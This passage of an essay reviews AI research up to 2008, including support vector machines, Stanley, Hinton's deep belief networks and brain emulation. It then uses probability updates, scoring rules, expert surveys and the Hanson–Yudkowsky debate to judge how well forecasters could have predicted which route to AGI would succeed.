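multiplies the images pixel by pixel, adds up the results and squares the total. This gives the same answer as comparing the images on every product of two pixels. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 such products, but the kernel needs only 784 multiplications and a squaring. Training also finds the best possible boundary for the chosen kernel and settings, while backpropagation may settle on a worse solution than the network is capable of. Theorists could even prove limits on how many errors to expect on new examples.

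The most famous success was a driverless car called Stanley. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won the next race with Stanley, which drove 132 miles in just under seven hours. Four other vehicles also finished.

Thrun's approach, *probabilistic robotics*, represents a robot's information as probabilities. The car's software kept a distribution over possible positions instead of a single estimate. It predicted how the distribution would change as the car moved, then corrected it with each new sensor reading, giving more weight to more reliable sensors. The software also allowed for uncertainty when detecting obstacles. A small error in measuring the car's tilt could make flat ground look like a wall, so the software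 checked whether a difference in height was larger than such errors would explain.

Stanley also learned while driving. Its lasers could identify smooth ground only a short distance ahead, so the software used the camera image of that ground to find similar ground farther away. The car carried six computers with Pentium M processors, which were common in laptops.

The reader who told Yudkowsky that serious researchers had moved on cited Thrun and Andrew Ng, also at Stanford, as examples. Yudkowsky called the field's standard textbook "gorgeous". He had met Thrun and found him smart, "but not quite Bayesian-to-the-uttermost-core". Researchers could explain these methods much better than a large neural network. But people still had to choose the variables, the kernel or the sensors for each problem, and none of the methods came with a theory of how a machine might do that itself.

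### Training a deep network one layer at a time

Backpropagation worked for neural networks with one or two layers between input and output, but researchers usually had trouble training deeper ones. Hinton and colleagues solved part of this problem in 2006 with the *deep belief network*, which is related to Pearl's networks and has several layers of hidden causes. Hinton's *An efficient way to learn deep generative models* describes two difficulties with such a network: working out the hidden causes from the visible data, and adjusting the connections so that the network becomes more likely to generate that data.

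Their solution was to train one layer at a time. The process starts with the pixels of an image and a single layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit turns on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is a constant for that unit plus the weighted sum of its inputs. The hidden units then produce a reconstruction of the image, and the reconstruction determines a new state for the hidden units. The program changes the weight between pixel i and hidden unit j in proportion to

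⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the reconstruction.

Each term measures how often the pixel and the hidden unit are on together. The weight goes up if that happens more often with real images than with reconstructions, and down if it happens less often. The reconstructions gradually come to look more like the real images.

The program then freezes these weights and treats the activity of the hidden units as data for another layer, which it trains in the same way. After training all the layers, it adjusts the whole network together. In the first stage, the lower layers can learn from unlabelled images. Hinton and colleagues proved that with an exact but slow version of the procedure, adding a layer can't reduce a certain lower bound on the probability the network gives to the data. The faster version they used in practice has no such guarantee.

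They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their network had three hidden layers, of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, and about 1.7 million weights. Training took about a week. In the basic version of the test, a program gets no information about which pixels are next to each other. Other methods did better by using this information, often by training on altered copies of the images as well.

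| Method | Version of the test | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | Basic | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | Basic | 1.4% |
| Best network trained by backpropagation alone | Basic | 1.51% |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar image) | Basic | 2.8% |
| Convolutional neural network, with distorted copies | With image knowledge | 0.4% |
| Support vector machine, with shifted copies | With image knowledge | 0.56% |
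| Hand-coded matching of shapes | With image knowledge | 0.63% |

The deep belief network beat the support vector machine by only about 15 images out of 10,000. When Hinton and colleagues trained the network for another six weeks, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. The lowest error in the table belongs to a *convolutional* network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image. Its builders had trained it with ordinary backpropagation and published the result in 2003.

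Hinton and colleagues also wrote that their network had about as many adjustable values as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, and they thought that matching human shape recognition might take much bigger networks. In 2007 other researchers noted that people had tested deep networks only on fairly simple problems, such as recognising digits, where many methods worked well. They tried some harder images and called the results promising.

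Hinton presented these ideas to a wider audience in a talk at Google in late 2007. He blamed the disappointments of earlier decades on a shortage of labelled data and on very slow learning in deep networks. Training one layer at a time helped with both. He described a network that learns to reproduce an input image through layers that narrow to a few dozen units and then widen again. Because everything must pass through the narrow middle, the units there learn a compact summary of the image. A small second network can then learn from relatively few labels to use this summary to name the digit in the image. Hinton also showed how similar networks could help people find related documents quickly.

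### How promising did neural networks look?

People who remember this period disagree about what an observer should have made of it. Gwern later recalled that neural networks were "astonishingly unimpressive" in 2008. He had been interested in them because human brains are neural networks, so he thought artificial ones must eventually be able to reach AGI, but that seemed a very long way off. He wrote that even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who enthusiastically promoted his laboratory's neural networks, had nothing better to show than a win in a contest on simple handwritten digits. The laboratory's best-known wins in handwriting contests came in 2009, so if Gwern meant those, it had even less to show at the end of 2008.

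A commenter replied that Hinton's Google talk had already shown some promise. Because a network could learn without labels, it could use a lot of data, and one could run it in reverse to see what it produced for a given digit. The commenter remembered this as the first qualitative leap in decades and thought it had basically solved handwriting recognition.

Gwern's description fits the published results better. Convolutional networks had reached an error rate below 1% on MNIST by 1998, and support vector machines by 2002, so Hinton did not solve digit recognition. But the commenter was right that the method mattered more than the score. Hinton had shown that a network with several layers could learn mostly from unlabelled data, which was far more plentiful than labelled data. Anyone who watched the talk in 2007 could have noticed this, but its importance was much easier to see after neural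 networks had succeeded, which is when both men were writing.

### What had not happened yet

Nearly all the results that people now cite for large neural networks came after 2008.

| Year | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Raina, Madhavan and Ng train deep belief networks on graphics cards | Training runs up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor, and a network with 100 million weights takes about a day instead of several weeks |
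| 2009 | ImageNet | Researchers get a collection of 3.2 million labelled photographs, which later grows much larger |
| 2012 | AlexNet | A convolutional network with 60 million weights wins the ImageNet contest with 15.3% errors, against 26.2% for the runner-up |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | A program that combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 with no handicap |
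| 2017 | Transformers | Google researchers introduce the design behind today's language models |
| 2020 | Scaling laws for language models | Researchers at OpenAI show that errors in predicting text fall smoothly as networks, data and computation grow |

Many of the methods behind later successes already existed in 2008. AlexNet used convolution and backpropagation, which researchers had combined by 1990, and AlphaGo used the search method that had made MoGo successful. But in 2008 nobody had trained a neural network on millions of labelled photographs, and computer Go was still far below AlphaGo's level. MoGo had a nine-stone handicap when it beat a professional on a full-size board that year, whereas AlphaGo later won on equal terms.

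The scaling laws gave forecasters a curve to extend. If nothing else holds a language model back, its prediction error L depends on its number of weights N roughly as

L ∝ N^(−0.076),

so doubling the number of weights reduces the error by about 5%. Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, wrote that he was usually willing to trust the trend on a graph, but could not remember any performance graphs for neural networks from the years before they succeeded. He asked which graph he should have believed. Banko and Brill had published one in 2001, and one of its four rising lines belonged to a perceptron. But it showed a network with a single layer learning to choose between words like "then" and "than".

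## How an ideal forecaster would have divided the odds

Nobody who read the record of AI research at the end of 2008 could have deduced which approach would produce the first AGI. A careful forecaster could still have divided the odds among the possible approaches. This takes a list in which every case has a place and no case has two:

- explicit theory, in which researchers work out how intelligence works and design a machine from that understanding
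- learning, in which developers give general learning methods a great deal of data and computation, and the machine gets most of its abilities from training
- copying the brain, in which engineers scan a human brain and reproduce it in software
- accumulation, in which many people build separate parts and collect knowledge until the whole amounts to general intelligence

Real projects mix these routes, so the forecaster needs a rule for hybrids. A fair rule is to count each system under the route that supplies most of its abilities. A trained network then counts as learning even if its designers borrowed an idea from the brain or proved a theorem about the network. The odds also assume that somebody eventually builds AGI.

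### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out an unusually detailed plan for copying the brain, based on a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They argued that engineers need a database of the brain's parts, the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and some theory to tell which data matter. In their view, engineers do not need to know how the brain's activity produces intelligence.

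The plan requires a way to scan a whole brain, software that turns the scans into a model, and a computer fast enough to run it. The speed needed depends on how much detail the model needs. Someone who emulates an old computer copies what its chips do to the bits and ignores the electric currents underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain also has a level below which details don't matter. If it has no such level, emulation is infeasible.

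They polled the workshop informally, and most people placed that level somewhere between the firing of single neurons and the chemistry inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom then extended two price trends to find the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power:

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
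| Firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations in each part | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

A billion-dollar project could start about 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years earlier on the other trend. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if emulating the brain at the electrical level is enough.

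This route is easier to forecast because people can measure how far away it is, while Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that nobody had a clear measure of the distance to AI. But the years in the table cover only computers, and emulation also needs scanners. The workshop thought these would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres across the whole brain (a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide). Biologists had published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but by 2008 nobody had turned it into a working emulation.

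Copying the brain therefore looked feasible but slow, and other routes to AGI had decades to overtake it. It still looks that way. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the first emulated human brain in the next few decades rather than the next few years.

### Hanson's case for many small parts

Hanson thought emulation would probably come first. His argument for accumulation was about AI that people program themselves.

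In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a few key insights were enough to pull far ahead of everyone else, this team should have done it. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky collected, he wrote that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

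Hanson made the same point about minds by distinguishing *architecture*, a system's most important and least modular features, from *content*, its many small modular ones. His example was the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s wrote Eurisko, a program Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture is overrated, and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He then started Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knows enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and thought anyone who admired Eurisko so much should consider the lesson its creator drew from it.

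Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless and its knowledge almost entirely fake. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string. Deep Blue would still play chess just as well, but Cyc would have little left besides counting and some simple logic. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it is a bad test of the knowledge that conversation requires.

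Hanson was right about the test, but Cyc's record was better evidence. He conceded that after more than twenty years of work, Cyc seemed to hold so small a fraction of common sense that it gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon. This should have lowered a forecaster's odds on accumulation, at least where people have to enter the knowledge by hand.

He raised a stronger objection to the theory route when he asked how often great insights occur and how many of them building AGI would take. He did not find the track record encouraging. Yudkowsky wanted to settle first whether compact insights exist.

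The two men were talking about different factors in one product:

P(theory comes first) = P(compact insights exist) × P(somebody finds them first, if they exist).

Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that a compact theory of intelligence exists and, if it does, gives researchers a 50% chance of finding it before another route succeeds. The theory route then has a 35% chance. Yudkowsky's best arguments, such as those from the genome and from chimpanzees, can only raise the 70%, while Hanson's questions concern the 50%. If the work requires ten insights, as Yudkowsky guessed in 2011, it will take fifty years at one insight every five years, or twenty years at one every two. Backpropagation, which Yudkowsky considered a simple step, took seventeen years.

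Yudkowsky argued that improvements would be easy to find because evolution is a clumsy designer and human thinking has many visible flaws, so a designer could go well beyond human ability just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. That seems right. The flaws are good evidence that better minds are possible, but we can infer little from them about how soon anyone will know how to build one. When Hanson looked at AI research, he saw "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts" and far too little content.

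Hanson also told Yudkowsky that a good learning rule would not get an AI very far by itself, because it would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models get this content from training on human writing. Hanson was right about how much content would matter, although Cyc was the wrong model for how a machine would get it. By the rule for hybrids, language models count as learning, since training supplies most of what they can do. A judge who cared only about how much knowledge a system has, not how it was acquired, would give Hanson part of the credit.

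### A worked example

Before looking at AI's results, a forecaster might put 35% on explicit theory, 25% on learning, 20% on copying the brain and 20% on accumulation. These figures are illustrative, as are all the likelihood ratios applied to them.

Suppose that the record up to 2008 was three times as probable if AGI was going to come from learning as it was under any other route. The forecaster multiplies the 25 by three and leaves the other numbers alone, which gives 35, 75, 20 and 20. These add up to 150, so dividing each by 150 turns them back into probabilities. Learning ends up with 75/150, or 50%. The same steps with other ratios and another starting point give:

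| Starting odds | Ratio | Theory | Learning | Copying | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 25, 20, 20 | 1.5 | 31% | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| 35, 25, 20, 20 | 2 | 28% | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| 35, 25, 20, 20 | 3 | 23% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 60, 10, 15, 15 | 3 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The second forecaster, in the bottom row, accepts that the evidence favours learning by three to one and still thinks explicit theory is twice as likely. This forecaster started with a 10% credence in learning, or odds of 1 to 9, while the first started with 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Everything AI research had shown by 2008 triples the second forecaster's odds, which only raises their credence to the 25% at which the first began. To reach 50%, the second forecaster would need evidence favouring learning by nine to one.

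The starting odds therefore matter as much as the evidence in this example, and they are much harder to defend. A forecaster who justifies the 10% by citing neural networks' long history of disappointing results must leave that history out when choosing the ratio, or it will be counted twice. Giving every route an equal share isn't neutral either, because the shares depend on how the routes are divided. With four routes, learning would get 25%, but splitting it into neural networks and other learning methods would make five routes and raise learning's starting share to 40%.

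### How strongly did the record favour learning?

The results seen by 2008 seem to have been about twice as likely if AGI was going to come from learning as if it was going to come from a theory. In speech recognition, translation and choosing between easily confused words, programs improved as they got more data. If learning was the way to AGI, a forecaster should have given such results a chance of about 90%. If AGI was going to come from a theory, the chance was still perhaps 45%, because a method can be excellent at choosing between "then" and "than" without leading anywhere near general intelligence.

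A ratio of three assumes that learning methods would usually have stalled by 2008 if theory was going to win, and it is hard to see why they would have. Bayesian networks, kernel methods and the driverless car Stanley had also done well, and their builders understood them better than anyone understood a large neural network. Hinton's deep belief network, the most relevant result for what came later, had only narrowly beaten a support vector machine, a result that was nearly as likely whichever approach was going to win.

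A forecaster could also reach a large ratio by counting the same evidence several times. Giving each of four successes a ratio of 1.5 and multiplying them yields about five. Multiplying is valid only if the successes are independent once we know which route will win. Speech recognition and machine translation used the same formula, and the people who built translation systems had learned from those who built speech systems, so success in translation was much less surprising after success in speech recognition.

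On the other hand, a ratio of 1.5 looks slightly too low for comparing learning with accumulation. In speech, translation and reading, programs that learned from examples had overtaken programs with hand-written rules, which would be odd if hand-built knowledge was going to win in the end. This record is much weaker evidence about copying the brain, which nobody could yet attempt. A forecaster could therefore use separate ratios, for example 3 against accumulation and 1.5 against the other two. From the first starting point, learning then gets about 37% and explicit theory about 34%, close to the result of using a ratio of 2 throughout.

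So a forecaster who started with 25% on learning should have ended 2008 at around 40%, with slightly less on explicit theory. Many people could reasonably have started lower or higher. Learning's record made it unreasonable to neglect the approach but didn't justify confidence in it.

### Scoring the forecasts

When Yudkowsky posted a list of Kurzweil's old predictions, many of them wrong, Hanson commented that a fair score needs a probability for each prediction and someone else's forecast of the same events for comparison. Without them, he wrote, people can only guess what the forecaster had in mind.

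A common way to score a forecast is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, for someone who was certain and right. A forecaster who gave 40% to the route that occurred scores ln 0.4, or −0.92, and one who gave it 10% scores ln 0.1, or −2.30. The gap of 1.39 is ln 4, because the first forecaster gave the outcome four times the probability. A forecaster who gave it no chance scores minus infinity, which is a good reason never to rule out a route completely.

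This method rewards people for reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that learning comes first and a 60% chance that something else does. By saying so, the forecaster can expect an average score of

0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 = −0.67.

Announcing a bold 10% and 90% instead would bring the average down to

0.4 × ln 0.1 + 0.6 × ln 0.9 = −0.98.

Now compare someone who followed the evidence from the first starting point, using a ratio of two, with someone who started from 60% on theory and never updated:

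| Forecast | Score if learning comes first | Score if theory comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 28% theory, 40% learning, 16% copying, 16% accumulation | −0.92 | −1.27 |
| 60% theory, 10% learning, 15% copying, 15% accumulation | −2.30 | −0.51 |

People still disagree about whether anyone has built AGI, but if the large trained networks of 2026 lead to it, the first column will apply. Even then, the score alone isn't enough to tell who judged better in 2008. Someone who put 95% on learning would score −0.05 and beat both, though nothing known in 2008 justified such confidence.

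### Why the route and the date need separate odds

Moravec forecast the price of computing well but expected robots with modular, hand-coded programs. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI may turn out to be close, but he expected researchers to build it by working out the brain's methods. A single grade for either man would hide which parts of his forecast were right.

The two questions are still connected, because the routes run at different speeds. Suppose a forecaster in 2008 gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives by 2030. If it comes that early, there is hardly time to copy a brain, so emulation gets only a 2% chance of being the route. If AGI comes later, emulation gets 22%. The overall chance for emulation is then

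0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.16, or 16%.

This matches the forecaster's odds in the table but contains more information. If strong evidence appeared that AGI would arrive before 2030, the forecaster should cut the odds of emulation from 16% to nearly 2%, even without learning anything new about brain scanning.

The routes also differ in how well anyone can predict when they would lead to AGI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish *grind*, progress that comes from a lot of hard work and money, from *insight*. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Publishers' release dates for video games, for example, are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making games involves plenty of creative work. Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers posed in 1859.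 Mathematicians rarely even try to say when somebody will solve such a problem.

Brain emulation is mostly grind, and Armstrong and Sotala thought it one of the few routes whose supporters had made a convincing case for this. A theory of intelligence is mostly insight, so a forecaster should spread the odds of its arrival over a very wide range, including the next few years and the next few centuries. Learning falls in between. A forecaster could extrapolate the price of computing, as Legg did for his range of 2018 to 2036, but nobody knew how much computing power training would take or whether existing methods were good enough. Armstrong and Sotala noted that forecasts based on computing power treat AI as pure grind, and that many of them never argue that no new insight is needed.

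### What contemporaries believed

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build AGI. The survey took place in March 2009, ten weeks after the cut-off. Eleven participants were academics, six of them doctoral students, and all but four said they were doing AI research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

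Survey respondents also said which kind of software they expected the first AGIs to use. The options included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded knowledge base, mathematical theory and a design that integrated several approaches. A clear majority preferred an integrated design. Probability theory had the most support among the specific techniques, but none of them had strong support from more than a few people.

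This is closest to accumulation, so these researchers would probably have put more than 20% on that route. The answers don't match the four routes exactly, though, because an integrated design could also be built from a theory or learn most of what it knows. The list also omitted the option that matters most in hindsight, a fairly simple learning method with vastly more computation.

When asked how an extra $100 billion a year would change the dates, most survey participants thought it would make little difference. (A typing error meant that some of them read $1 billion.) Many said that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and some feared that so much money would slow the field down by turning scholars into fundraisers and administrators. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere, since the participants stood to gain from such funding. The belief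 that AGI needed ideas rather than resources was evidently common among AGI researchers, well beyond Yudkowsky's institute. Companies have since spent sums of that size on AI, largely on data centres, and capabilities have improved a great deal.

With only 21 participants, each person accounts for almost 5% of the sample. AI Impacts also points out that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably much more optimistic than other experts. Two earlier polls suggest how much the choice of respondents matters. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, organisers asked academic AI researchers when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. A year later the futurist Bruce Klein asked a similar question online, and most of his 888 respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence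 within half a century.

Experts in different fields also favored different routes. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a poll begun in 2012, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of respondents from AGI conferences picked whole-brain emulation, while none of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI authors did.

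### Did expertise help?

Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from others. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

The experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) expected AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. The theory failed, because only 12 of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate named a date within five years of their expected death.

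Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of adding anything on this question. The experts' dates were so far apart that most of them must have been badly wrong. But as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged, the results don't show that experts and non-experts were equally accurate. Journalists may have repeated what experts told them, which would make the two groups look alike even if the experts had good reasons. A suspicious pattern across all the forecasts also doesn't refute any one of them. Legg's date of 2025 was 16 years away when he defended it in 2009, and it has held up well.

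Their explanation for the poor performance is more useful than the comparison. People become reliable judges when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Nobody who forecasts AGI gets this kind of feedback. Later surveys suggest that the problem has persisted. According to tables compiled by AI Impacts, a 2022 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences gave a median date of 2060 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. In a survey one year later, the median was 2047.

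### Listening to experts who disagree

Armstrong and Sotala argue that if people with the same training and experience reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from that background, and an outsider should discount them. This goes a little too far, because one side may understand something the other has missed, even if an outsider can't tell which.

An outsider can average the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert gives learning an 80% chance and another gives it 5%. An outsider who trusts both equally should say about 43%. Trusting the first expert twice as much as the second raises this to 55%, and doing the reverse lowers it to 30%. Even with this fairly strong preference for one expert, the outsider is at least 25 percentage points from either. An outsider in 2008 who listened to Yudkowsky, Hanson, Moravec and Legg therefore had good reason to keep a substantial probability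 on every route, whatever each of them thought of the others' plans.

Counting how many researchers held each view would have been a poor way to set the odds. The selection effect that weakened Legg's informal poll of his colleagues also applies to conferences, so the majority view would have depended on which conference an outsider attended.

A forecaster would have done better to ask each expert about matters on which they had received feedback. A translation researcher at Google had many times added more text and learned within weeks whether the scores improved. An outsider should have trusted such a person almost completely on whether translation improves with data, but hardly more than any other intelligent person on whether the same method would lead to AGI. The same goes for a neuroscientist on the rewired ferrets, or an engineer on the price of computing. Nobody had a track record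 of judging how all these pieces fit together, and the experts' confidence did not make up for that.

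## Forecasting error or bad luck

Anyone judging the 2008 bet today knows how it turned out, and psychologists have found that knowing the outcome makes people judge decisions unfairly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a man who chose an 80% chance of 300 dollars, worth 240 dollars on average, over a certain 200 dollars. Undergraduates rated his decision on a scale from −30 to +30. Their average rating was 7.5 when they read that he had won and −6.5 when they read that he had won nothing, though the odds were the same in both cases.

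This is *outcome bias*. In another experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions, such as whether to perform a risky heart operation, and each student saw decisions with both good and bad outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They showed different outcomes to different people, and the outcomes still affected the ratings.

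*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave five groups of people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Four of the groups were also told how the war ended, each with a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. On average, people who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. False endings also raised people's estimates of the ending they had read.

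The size of this effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper and two failures. The successful replication, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated one of the paper's later experiments.

Both biases make the bet look worse than it was. They could also distort the estimate that a careful forecaster would have put about 40% on learning by the end of 2008, because anyone making that estimate today knows that learning succeeded. The record of AI research may have been no more favourable to learning than to anything else. If so, the illustrative forecaster would have stayed at 25% on learning and 35% on explicit theory, and Yudkowsky's miss would be smaller.

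Fischhoff could measure hindsight bias because one group had not been told the outcome. The closest equivalent here is the people who wrote about AI before neural networks succeeded, so it matters whether any of them did better than Yudkowsky with the same evidence. It also matters whether that evidence supported his confidence, and whether he changed his mind when more arrived. Later revisions show whether his views depended on evidence, though they can't show that his odds were sound in 2008.

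### Garfinkel's case for error

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the most detailed case against Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should not trust Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI more than those of other smart people who have thought about it for a long time, and supported this with a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

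In the most relevant forecast, from 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The Institute was also planning a programming language called Flare, whose developers expected to use it to solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that a successor to his theory in *Levels of Organization* would save time and might let the project manage with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant. Garfinkel knew of nothing significant that anyone had since built on this work.

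Yudkowsky's original passage about 2008 or 2010 was more cautious than the quotation makes it sound. He called the date only a guess that depended heavily on funding, and he gave a fifteen-year range, which has also passed. By December 2008, the first of the two years he thought most likely was nearly over, and the Institute was nowhere near building an AGI. This gave him evidence that the theory was harder to find than he had thought.

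Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky, in his debate with Hanson, had offered very weak reasons to believe that a small team with a few insights and little computing power could suddenly transform the world. He was willing to accept, from the size of the genome, that about ten million lines of code might be enough for a mind. But he pointed out that computing power could still be the main obstacle, because a short program may need an enormous computer. Hanson had put more weight on computing power and content, which Garfinkel thought fitted later progress better. He noted, though, that Hanson had not foreseen deep learning either and had praised Cyc.

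Gwern was amazed that anyone could think deep learning's success had vindicated Hanson, since very simple, general designs had taken over whole fields that specialists used to handle separately. Yudkowsky has also claimed that he did better than Hanson. They have a good case on generality, but Gwern's own description includes a vast increase in computing power, which Yudkowsky had thought unnecessary.

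Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He also saw around a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something. A list of selected failures can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look reckless. If that forecaster makes forty predictions, each with 80% confidence, about eight should fail, and a critic could list five of them.

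Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists and picked the examples that came to mind. He had meant to argue that these were the main beliefs guiding Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, but dropped the claim because he was not sure he could defend it. He conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about trust, but still thought the record suggested a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

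The selection is less of a problem for the prediction that a small team could build AGI from theory. People plan years of work around very few of their predictions, so a critic can't have searched through dozens of such predictions to find one that failed.

A better way to avoid cherry-picking is to choose the document before looking for mistakes. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* does this by examining only the collected debate, and only those predictions for which the next fifteen years or so had produced strong evidence. One reader commented that the importance of computing power was the surprising thing, given Yudkowsky's view.

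### Can a forecaster disown a forecast?

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he disowned his early writings long ago. His website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He was about 21 when he made the 2001 guess. One defender compared the criticism to digging up somebody's high-school essays.

Another commenter answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. This is true, but an old mistake is weaker evidence about someone who has since changed how they reason. Garfinkel had looked for such a change and found that Yudkowsky's discussions of his early errors were mostly about his failure to take the danger of AI seriously and did not address his overconfidence about technology.

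Garfinkel slightly understated what Yudkowsky had admitted. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky describes his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted self-improving AI in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. A character in the dialogue complains that the futurist did not even give a probability distribution, and Yudkowsky replies that almost nobody did so in 1999. He presents his younger self as plainly wrong, but gives him credit for making predictions clear enough to fail.

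The beliefs that matter for the 2008 bet are the ones Yudkowsky kept. He stopped expecting that a powerful AI would be safe without special effort, and he stopped naming dates. But in 2005 he still thought that a few brilliant people with the right theory could build AGI, and in 2011 he was still picturing a brain in a box in a basement, so he could not disown this belief as a youthful mistake.

### Was everyone except Legg wrong?

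The case for bad luck relies heavily on Gwern's 2023 statement that "everyone except Shane Legg was wrong" about the prospects and timing of deep learning, in which he included himself. He added that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, and had mainly objected that nobody could make such opaque systems safe. If nearly every informed person made the same mistake, perhaps the evidence in 2008 was misleading and Yudkowsky was merely unlucky.

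Taken literally, Gwern's claim is too strong. Hinton was already confident in deep networks in 2007, although he was not forecasting AGI. Gwern himself rated Moravec "pretty good", and Yudkowsky has credited Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, with predicting that deep learning would work at all. The claim is more plausible if it means very few people were right about both the method and the date.

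Even so, one successful forecaster may prove very little. Suppose fifty people publish forecasts, and each has a 5% chance of getting both the method and the rough date right by luck. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92, or 92%.

People remember the forecaster who was right and forget most of the others, so we would expect to find somebody like Legg even if nobody in 2008 had any skill at forecasting AGI.

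Legg's date is especially easy to explain this way. About a third of the experts Armstrong and Sotala examined named a date 16 to 25 years away, which means 2025 to 2034 for someone writing in 2009. A person could follow this habit without knowing anything about neural networks or computer prices.

His prediction that AGI would come from learning is harder to attribute to luck, because he made several connected predictions that also more or less came true. However, much of the neuroscience behind them did not hold up.

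A forecaster can be right by luck when two mistakes cancel out. Legg had some of this luck. He underestimated the computing power that training would need, but companies later spent far more on it than anyone was spending in 2009. His main reasons, that computing would become much cheaper and that one learning method might produce many abilities, both held up. His success is moderate evidence that people could have done better in 2008. The evidence would be stronger if other people had reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

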